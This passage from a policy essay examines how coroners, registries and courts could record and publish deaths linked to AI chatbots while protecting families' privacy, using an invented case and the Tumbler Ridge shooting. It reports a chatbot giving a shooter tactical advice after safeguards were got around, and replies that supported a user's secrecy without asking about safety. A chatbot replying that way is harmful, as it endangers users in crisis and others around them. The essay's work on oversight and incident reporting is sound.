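| Prevention of future deaths report | Coroner | Only if the coroner sees a continuing risk and thinks somebody should act | Usually |
| US violent death system | State health departments | Yes, but perhaps without the chatbot | Totals only; researchers can apply for more |
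| Australia's coronial database | Coroners' offices | Yes, but perhaps without the chatbot | No; approved users only |
| California SB 243 | Chatbot companies | No | Yes, as totals |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The largest AI developers | No | The companies need not publish reports |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most powerful models | Possibly, if the company sees a causal link | No duty to publish |

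Oregon has also legislated on AI companions, in SB 1546. But in May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted only the EU, California and New York as having passed laws requiring reports of AI incidents. They also found that different parts of the EU system receive reports under the EU's AI Act and have no duty to combine them.

It would be better to make companies report involvement instead of cause. If a coroner, a police force or a relative tells a company that a user has died by suicide, the company could be required to tell a public body whether the person had used the system in the last month and whether it had flagged anything. The company would not have to admit fault, so its lawyers would have less to dispute. Companies would be right to object that many of the deaths they reported had nothing to do with their systems, but the public body would need those deaths for comparison.

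Ordinary complaints are no substitute for a legal duty. In September 2025, researchers used a test account for a 13-year-old in Ireland to send OpenAI 20 reports of harmful replies through the company's form. They received one answer in two weeks, and it did not identify which report it was about, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test is more than a year old, and a formal letter from a coroner would presumably get more attention. But a bereaved parent who reports a dangerous reply through the form may not know whether anyone has read the report.

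### Counting from the news

Without official data, researchers have to count news reports. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 American matches for 2025 in the OECD's monitor, but these covered just three individual cases. They also searched the public AI Incident Database and found two matches for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Because one entry in that database can represent many people, the estimated number of harms rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

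Almost all of that increase came from two entries. One was based on OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on a review of chatbot characters designed to promote various harms. Only six of the twelve matches for 2025 described individual people, and three were reports of safety tests in which no user was harmed. A politician could therefore truthfully cite the database as evidence of either six cases or a hundred thousand.

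Mengesha and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify, before they count, who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and over what period. They also rank evidence by quality, with direct measurement by an authoritative source at the top, and recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range is too wide. For chatbots and self-harm they found no source in the top rank, so they had to combine OpenAI's percentages with estimates of web traffic. As of May 2026, Google had not published comparable figures for Gemini. A figure from Google for how many of its users show signs of suicidal intent would improve the estimate more than another year of reading newspapers.

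The AI Incident Database's (2025) entry for a single death has other weaknesses. It gives Adam Raine's name and date of death, the company, the product and model, and nine overlapping groups of people harmed, from his family to "chatbot users". It marks the company's role as alleged, which is more careful than the OECD's entry about Walker. But the editors added the case on 26 August 2025, the day his parents sued and 137 days after he died. Because the information comes from news reports, an entry like this can name the boy but lack what an engineer or an epidemiologist would need, such as which safeguards operated and what else was happening in his life.

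### A minimum common record

A more useful record would leave out the name and include those facts. It would need to be short enough for a busy coroner to complete and consistent enough across countries for researchers to combine the results. The version below has 15 fields. The last column shows the answers for M., a fictional person. The details of the company's flag are also invented.

| Field | What to enter | M. (invented) |
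|---|---|---|
| 1. Record number | A random number; the coroner keeps the key | 0417 |
| 2. Place and time | Country, year and quarter | England, first quarter |
| 3. Age | A band, not a birthday | 18 to 24 |
| 4. Kind of death | Suicide, homicide or undetermined, and who decided | Suicide; coroner |
| 5. Reason for review | Relative's request, company flag, device search or random sample | Relative's request |
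| 6. Use in the last 30 days | Yes, no or unknown | Yes |
| 7. System | Product, model version, text or voice | ChatGPT, text; OpenAI confirmed the version |
| 8. Length of use | In months | Five |
| 9. Missing evidence | What the reviewers could not see | One temporary chat |
| 10. What the user disclosed | Codes only, no quotations | Burden; concealment |
| 11. How the chatbot replied | Codes only, noting the last week separately | Pointed to people; supported secrecy; last week: no question about risk |
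| 12. What the company detected | Flag, human review and action: yes, no or no answer | Flag, yes; review, no; action, no |
| 13. Possible roles | A grade and a confidence level for each | Supplied something: unlikely, moderate. Deepened isolation: possible, low. Failed to interrupt: possible, moderate. Helped: probable, high |
| 14. Other contributors considered | Broad categories | Health, study, family |
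| 15. Follow-up | Report, reply, change made and test results | Report sent; reply due |

The fifth field matters most for statistics. Only the randomly sampled cases can show how common a failure is, but there don't need to be many of them. Suppose reviewers read 100 randomly chosen logs in a year and find that in 20 of them the chatbot never asked about safety after the person disclosed distress. The true proportion would probably lie between about 13% and 29%. That estimate is imprecise, but far better than anything newspapers can provide, and repeating the review for a few years would show whether newer models were doing better.

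The 13th and 14th fields are meant to prevent the mistake in the OECD's entry about Walker. A reviewer who can enter only "AI involved: yes" cannot record that the chatbot probably helped in November and may have failed in February. Listing the other contributors reminds readers that more was happening in M.'s life than conversations with a chatbot. The categories are deliberately vague. "Family" could mean a separation, a bereavement or a sick grandparent, so M.'s father would not have to see his marriage described in a national database.

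The company should supply only the model version and what it detected. The coroner and the readers fill in the rest, which the company cannot edit. The record should distinguish "no answer" from "no", because a company that did not search should not get credit for finding nothing. The body that keeps the records could then publish how often each company answers. A confidential national inquiry, like the one already used for mental health patients, would be well suited to keep the records, and it could share totals with companies and foreign registries without sharing individual records.

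Company lawyers will worry that families could use a completed record in court, but the risk is small because a record without a name or a quotation adds little to what a family's lawyers can already demand. Coroners may reasonably object to more paperwork, but most of the fields come from a review that has already taken place. In the great majority of suicides there is no full review, and the coroner would complete only the first six fields. Someone who knew M. might still recognise the case from the combination of age, season and product, so the inquiry should not publish individual records without de-identifying them further.

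M.'s coroner would send OpenAI a report as well as completing the record. Suppose the company has replied to questions by explaining that a newer model is in use, but has given no test results. The invented statement of concern might read:

> Five days before the death, M. told ChatGPT about feeling like a burden to everyone. The reply was sympathetic but included no question about M.'s safety and no suggestion to contact anyone. I have not found that the reply contributed to the death. OpenAI has since replaced the model but has given me no evidence of how the new one responds to similar messages. I am concerned that other users in crisis may receive the same kind of reply.

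The third sentence is unusual, but it would protect both sides. OpenAI could not complain that the coroner had blamed it, and M.'s mother could not reasonably read the report as a verdict against the company. Both parents should see the wording first, because the report will carry M.'s name unless the Chief Coroner agrees to remove it.

If OpenAI replies on the 50th day with a change and test results, the coroner has no power to judge whether they are good enough. The national inquiry could enter both in the last field of M.'s record and then check the records of people who died after using the new version. If the chatbot still often failed to ask about safety in their conversations, the next coroner can write to OpenAI with evidence from more than one death.

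## Publishing findings without exposing the family

The coroner's warning to OpenAI will normally appear on the judiciary's website with M.'s name on it, where anyone can find it years later. M.'s father doesn't want strangers to read about his family, but M.'s mother might feel that a report about "a young adult in England" had erased her child.

### Four ways to publish

| Form | Existing example | Main strength | Main weakness |
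|---|---|---|---|
| Named public report | Coroners' reports in England and Wales | Anyone can check it against what they know | It stays searchable, and relatives are easy to trace from it |
| Anonymised case report | English and Welsh reviews of deaths linked to domestic abuse, which use pseudonyms | It keeps the order of events | People who knew the person will probably recognise them |
| Pooled figures | The UK's confidential inquiry into suicide | Little risk to any one family | They cannot show how a conversation went wrong |
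| Confidential findings with published recommendations | Many American child death reviews | Witnesses can speak frankly | Outsiders cannot tell whether the facts support the recommendations |

The argument for publishing names comes from open justice, the principle that the public should be able to see what courts do and why. Lord Rodger, a UK Supreme Court judge, added in 2010 that people take more interest in a story about someone they can identify, so a report without names may go unread. Molly Russell's name and photograph probably built more support for the Online Safety Act than a table of figures could have.

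Open justice is mainly a check on people who hold power, which here was the company rather than M. A reviewer can name the company, the product and the model version without identifying the user. An anonymised report that also called OpenAI "a technology provider" would shield the company from that check.

Pooled figures should be enough for most deaths, because most reviews will find nothing the public needs to know about one person. A case report is worth the extra risk when the order of events matters. For example, the reply M. received on 24 February looks worse once a reader knows that in November M. had taken the chatbot's advice to see a doctor. Findings are best kept confidential when even a disguised account would expose somebody, but the reviewer should still publish what they asked the company to address and how it answered.

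Some families want publicity. Ellen Roome and Molly Russell's father campaigned under their children's names, and Sophie Rottenberg's mother wrote about her in a newspaper. Families who want privacy seldom explain why in public, so legislators and journalists mostly hear from families who want attention. A family's wishes can also change. Parents who welcome attention in the first year may no longer want it by the third, and an eight-year-old brother will one day search for his own surname online. An official can add a name to an anonymous report later but can't withdraw one that has been published, so when relatives disagree it is safer to leave the name out at first.

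### Imitation and the rules on reporting suicide

Publication can also endanger strangers. In a 2020 *BMJ* paper, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues pooled the research on news reports and suicide. They found that suicides rose by 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%) in the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. When the reports gave the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. England and Wales have about 500 suicides a month, so a 13% rise would mean about 65 more deaths.

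For ordinary reporting, the estimated increase was 0.2% per article, and the interval included no effect. A single coroner's report about an unknown 19-year-old is therefore unlikely to cause a measurable rise. A chatbot case that stays in the news for a year may have an effect closer to that of a celebrity's death, but nobody seems to have measured this. The studies cannot rule out that grief for the celebrity, rather than the coverage, caused some of the extra deaths.

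Some coverage may help prevent suicides. In an Austrian study from 2010, Niederkrotenthaler found that suicides fell after articles about people who had got through a suicidal crisis, which researchers call the Papageno effect. A report on M. could truthfully mention the visit to the doctor in November, which shows that M. sought help and got it.

The evidence on killings is more disputed. Sherry Towers and colleagues estimated in 2015 that each American school shooting prompted an average of 0.22 more over a period averaging 13 days. In a 2018 study of mass killings, Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek found no more clustering than chance would produce. Even if they are right about the short term, some attackers study earlier attackers for years, which is a good reason to leave plans and boasts out of published findings.

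New Zealand has some of the strictest rules on reporting suicide. Under its Coroners Act, nobody may publish the method of a suspected suicide, or any detail that suggests it, without an exemption from the chief coroner. Until a coroner has ruled, people may describe the death only as a suspected suicide. The maximum fine is NZ$5,000 for a person and NZ$20,000 for a company. These rules apply to the family as well as the press, and they do little for privacy because newspapers may still name the person who died. A coroner has a separate power to ban publication of evidence to protect personal privacy. An American legislature would have difficulty copying these rules because the First Amendment protects truthful reporting. Even in New Zealand, people can read American court filings online.

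Most other countries rely on guidelines. Most British newspapers follow a code against giving excessive detail about the method. The World Health Organization also advises against prominent or repeated stories and against attributing a suicide to a single cause, and recommends telling readers where to find help. A headline like "Chatbot killed my son" goes against the advice about causes even if the article never mentions a method. Guidelines can work when editors follow them. Niederkrotenthaler and Gernot Sonneck estimated that Austria had 81 fewer suicides annually after introducing guidelines in 1987, with a wide interval of 13 to 149.

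Coroners can follow similar rules in court. In England and Wales, a coroner can close an inquest hearing to the public only for national security, not to prevent embarrassment. But the coroner decides which documents the inquest needs and can often summarise one instead of reading it aloud. M.'s coroner could tell the hearing that M. had described feeling like a burden and was not asked about safety, without showing the exchange on a screen. The Chief Coroner can also redact a prevention of future deaths report before publishing it.

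### Death images and the family's own privacy

*National Archives v. Favish* (2004) is the best-known American ruling on what bereaved families can keep private. Vincent Foster, a lawyer in President Clinton's White House, died in 1993, and five investigations concluded that it was suicide. Allan Favish, a lawyer who doubted their conclusion, asked for photographs of the scene under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records. The Supreme Court unanimously refused his request.

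The court held that the statute protects the relatives' own privacy, so it did not need to decide whether the dead have any. It also reasoned that a record released to one person is released to everyone. Someone who wants such pictures in order to expose official misconduct must therefore go beyond suspicion and offer evidence that would lead a reasonable person to think the misconduct might have happened.

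The reasoning in *Favish* is a useful guide to handling conversation logs, although the decision does not bind newspapers or decide what a judge may seal in a lawsuit. A photograph of a body reveals almost nothing about a company, whereas half of a log is the output of the company's product. Weighing the family's privacy against the public interest might therefore favour publishing the chatbot's replies and withholding the user's messages. But chatbots often repeat what the user has just told them, so somebody would have to edit the replies as well.

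Another possible compromise is to publish an accurate summary of the conversation log and withhold the log itself. After the Challenger space shuttle disaster, NASA similarly released a transcript of the crew's last words but withheld the recording, and in 1991 a federal court upheld that decision because of the families' privacy. The public learned what the astronauts had said without their children having to hear the recording on the news.

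### The Tumbler Ridge chats

In the Tumbler Ridge case, officials moved more slowly than journalists. On 10 February 2026 the shooter killed eight people, six of them children, and then died by suicide. The B.C. government reported that another 27 people were wounded. Three weeks later British Columbia's chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, ordered an inquest before a jury of five to seven people, according to the BC Coroners Service's *Chief coroner's statement on Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

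Baidwan wanted the inquest to examine how AI companies share information with police. According to CFJC Today's *Focus on mental health, public safety at inquest into Tumbler Ridge* (2026), he admitted he could not compel OpenAI to take part but expected most businesses to cooperate out of self-interest. Tumbler RidgeLines' *Chief coroner declares inquest, though details are still scarce* reported that he promised the case would not join the backlog of other inquests and expected it to run longer than the usual two weeks or less.

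By early December the coroners service appeared not to have announced a date. In late September, Bronskill (2026) reported in *RCMP boss Duheme says it's still too soon to release details* that the RCMP, the national police force, was still investigating. Baidwan had said in March that he usually waits for the police but might not need to in this case.

Other officials also sought the chats, with mixed results. CFJC Today reported that OpenAI voluntarily told the police it had found two accounts it believed were the shooter's, and that an officer applied on 6 March for an order to produce the records. The RCMP said in September that every company it had asked had complied. The office of British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information in February and ordered it to comply in September, but OpenAI challenged the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging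 B.C. privacy order* (2026). The attorney general, Niki Sharma, said on 21 September, as she announced the province's own lawsuit, that OpenAI had also refused to give the provincial government the chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026).

Three days later the American magazine *Mother Jones* published parts of it. The reporter, Mark Follman, had read "significant portions" of the two accounts and spoken to people who knew about them, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026) in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*. He reported that ChatGPT sometimes refused to discuss violence but at other times gave tactical advice. A second article followed on 19 November. OpenAI declined to answer his questions.

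The first article had quick political effects. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) reports that within a day Sharma had asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held to account. The federal AI minister's office said he had not known about these conversations. The families and the province had already sued before the article was published. The article did not establish whether OpenAI's software had flagged the second account. Only the system record can show this, and knowing it would be more useful for preventing another attack than anything the shooter typed.

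It is harder to judge how much the articles hurt the bereaved. In Owen (2026), *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’*, Sharma called the second one painful, but she was speaking as a politician, and nobody seems to have surveyed the families. News agencies repeated the chatbot's description of an attack on a classroom, which parents of murdered children could come across without looking for it. They also repeated how the shooter had got around the safeguards. Readers could have understood what OpenAI was accused of without either passage.

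The families, though, did not want silence. When OpenAI asked an American federal court to keep the logs sealed, the families and the other plaintiffs asked only for narrow redactions, and the province opposed sealing. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that OpenAI had not shown compelling reasons for secrecy. She ordered the release of most of the logs on 8 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Passages about weapons and explosives will be withheld, and the lawyers have 14 days to meet about how to file them under seal.

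Corley refused one redaction the plaintiffs wanted, which would have covered possible sexual content involving a minor. The shooter had told ChatGPT that she was a minor, and how it responded is central to the lawsuits. A jury may well need the exact words to decide that issue, but the public could probably judge the company nearly as well from a description.

Her ruling matters for other families too. OpenAI argued that the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 law that stops providers from revealing users' messages, required secrecy. Corley found that the company had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She did not rule that it never applies, but Suzanne Adams's estate can still cite her finding. She also thought a blanket seal was especially inappropriate because the press had already published so many of the conversations. A leak that embarrasses a company can therefore also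 weaken a relative's later request for privacy.

Corley noted that in more than a month, no person or body in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest. I would not read much into that, because a classmate named in the logs may never have heard of a motion filed in California.

An official release would have protected people better than the articles did, but so far it has been much slower. The court's redactions keep out the most dangerous passages, and the families had five days' notice. But the first official release was due almost ten months after the shooting, and by then the magazine had already shaped the argument. The police or the coroner could have published a one-page chronology in the summer, without quotations, giving the dates of both accounts, whether OpenAI had flagged each one, who had reviewed them and what the company did.

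The police could object that early publication might prejudice a prosecution. This objection is serious because, although the shooter is dead, Sharma has left it to the RCMP to decide whether to pursue charges against OpenAI. But it applies much more strongly to an account of who was to blame than to a list of dates. Air accident investigators routinely publish preliminary facts while the main investigation continues. An inquest could then publish the fuller account, and British Columbia limits how inquest proceedings are shared. In a notice for another inquest, the B.C. government (2026) forbade attendees to broadcast or publish the proceedings, and let accredited reporters make recordings only to check their notes. These limits should keep clips of a crying parent off social media.

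### Why removing the name is not enough

The shooter's logs could not be de-identified now, because anyone could match a sentence to the news coverage. Much less coverage can be enough to identify someone. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, bought hospital records from Washington state that contained no names. She compared them with 81 local news stories about people who had gone to hospital, and matched 35 of the stories to one record each. A local newspaper's report of M.'s inquest would help a stranger identify M. in the same way.

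A rough calculation shows how few details can identify M. Assume, using round numbers for illustration, that England and Wales have 60 suicides a year at age 19 and 500 between 18 and 24, spread evenly over the year and across 70 coroner areas, and that a quarter of these people had used ChatGPT in their last month.

| Detail | Exact version | Deaths a year that fit so far | Coarser version | Deaths a year that fit so far |
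|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 19 | 60 | 18 to 24 | 500 |
| Date | March | 5 | January to March | 125 |
| Place | One coroner area | 0.07 | England and Wales | 125 |
| Product | ChatGPT | 0.02 | ChatGPT | 31 |

If the report gave the exact details, a second death would almost never match them. Anyone who had heard of M. would know whom the report was about, and the age, month and area would be enough to identify M. even if the product were left out. The coarser details, which are close to those in the minimum common record, match about 31 people, including M.

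That number is too reassuring, because reviewers would fully examine only some of those deaths. If they read 100 randomly chosen logs a year, about eight would belong to people aged 18 to 24, or about two each quarter. A neighbour who knows that a coroner examined M.'s log would have only a few cases to choose from, and the words "parents separated" would probably be enough to identify M.'s.

Reviewers could publish the year instead of the quarter, but a company may replace its model several times in a year, so readers could no longer tell whether a bad reply came before or after a change. Giving the model version instead would narrow down the date again, since each version is in use for a limited time. Wider age bands would also remove useful information. Merging 17-year-olds with 24-year-olds, for example, would hide whether the protections OpenAI introduced for teenagers had worked.

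Pooled figures have the same problem when the numbers are small. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention hides counts below ten in its public death data. That rule would remove the count of eight young adults from the annual table. Reviewers could combine two years of data, but by then the company might have retired the model. The sensible compromise is to publish coarse figures and give the exact ones to people who can act on them, such as OpenAI's engineers and a national inquiry.

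### Twenty million logs

Courts have already considered whether de-identified chats are safe to share. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI, in the copyright litigation against it, to give newspapers 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit*, 2025). She refused to reconsider in December, citing the de-identification and the protective order (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, 2025).

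OpenAI wanted to hand over only conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. On 5 January 2026 Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order to hand over the whole sample, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). This precedent could help death reviews, because a company that chooses which conversations are relevant can leave out the worst. A random sample of deaths is useful only if nobody at the company has edited it.

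The order does not prove that such logs are safe to publish. In 2006, AOL, an internet company, published 20 million searches by about 650,000 customers, with a number in place of each name. Within days, *The New York Times* had identified one of them, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches. People tell a chatbot far more than they type into a search box. The copyright logs are safer mainly because the lawyers who read them must obey a protective order and have no reason to look for any particular user. After a death, curious people already know the person's name and look for the log that matches it.

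The copyright case also shows how disclosure can grow. By December Wang had ordered OpenAI to give the same 20 million logs to a second group of plaintiffs, according to the company's objection (OpenAI, 2025). In March 2026 she ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). There may have been good reasons for each step, but a family that agrees to share a de-identified log should get a written list of who will receive it and a promise that nobody will add to the list without asking them.

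### A release procedure

No existing procedure covers all of this, but parts of one exist. Reviews of deaths linked to domestic abuse in England and Wales let relatives read a draft in private and comment on it. The UK's data protection regulator recommends a "motivated intruder" test, in which somebody with no special knowledge tries to work out who an anonymous record is about. A release procedure for AI-involved deaths could combine them:

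1. The reviewer drafts the shortest account that supports the findings. It describes harmful replies by type, without any text that a reader could copy.
2. Someone outside the review spends two hours with the draft and a search engine, trying to identify the person who died and anybody else mentioned. The reviewer then removes or coarsens whatever gave them away.
3. On day 1, each close relative receives the draft separately. A third party sees only the passages about them, and the company sees only those about its system.
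4. Everyone has 21 days to object, in writing or by talking to someone who will write the objection down. Relatives can object to anonymity as well as to exposure.
5. By day 35, a person who took no part in the review decides each objection and gives reasons to whoever made it.
6. Relatives learn the release date a week ahead. It avoids the person's birthday and the anniversary of the death.
7. The published report includes a short note of what kinds of material are missing and why, without describing the material itself.

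For a coroner's report in England and Wales, the Chief Coroner could make the decision in the fifth step, since she already decides what to publish and did not hear the inquest. A hospital or company would have to appoint an outsider for its own review. The decision-maker should presume that a friend's secret stays out unless the finding makes no sense without it, and that a company's conduct stays in unless describing it would endanger somebody. When a company objects on the user's behalf, the decision-maker should ask the relatives whether they share the objection. In Tumbler Ridge, the plaintiffs mostly did not share the company's objection.

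A company should get only one round of objections, because it could use more to delay a damaging report. The procedure also must not delay the warning. It takes 42 days, so if the preview starts on the day M.'s coroner sends OpenAI the report, the procedure will end before the company's 56 days to reply are up.

Families who preview the report can correct facts and ask for cuts, but they shouldn't be able to rewrite findings they dislike. The decision-maker should refuse a cut that would change what the report means. For example, if the father asked to remove the separation from a list of possible contributors, making that cut would imply that only the chatbot and an exam had mattered. The word "family" could replace "separation" instead.

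### The decision about M.

In the invented case, M.'s mother wants the report to name M., and the father objects. The friend, who sees only one line, asks the coroner to remove the month in which M. lost sleep over a friend's problem, because M.'s classmates would work out whose problem it was. OpenAI asks the coroner to leave out the model version, calling it commercially sensitive.

The Chief Coroner agrees to remove M.'s name, because the danger to other users is just as clear without it. She also removes the line about the friend, which is unrelated to the reply of 24 February. The copies for OpenAI and Ofcom keep the model version, but the public copy gives only the year and the product. She withholds the version because it would help a reader work out when M. died, not to protect OpenAI's commercial interests. She tells the mother that the decision does not prevent her from speaking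 about her child.

The mother may well tell her story publicly. The inquest was public, so a local reporter could already have named M., and one interview with the mother would connect the anonymous report to the family. English law gives M. no privacy claim after death, but the father and the friend could each ask a court to stop the publication of their own private information. Going to court is expensive, and the court would weigh their claims against the mother's freedom to tell her story. The coroner should therefore write the anonymous version on the assumption that everyone in town will know it is about M., and leave out anything about the father or the friend that would hurt them if readers knew who they were.
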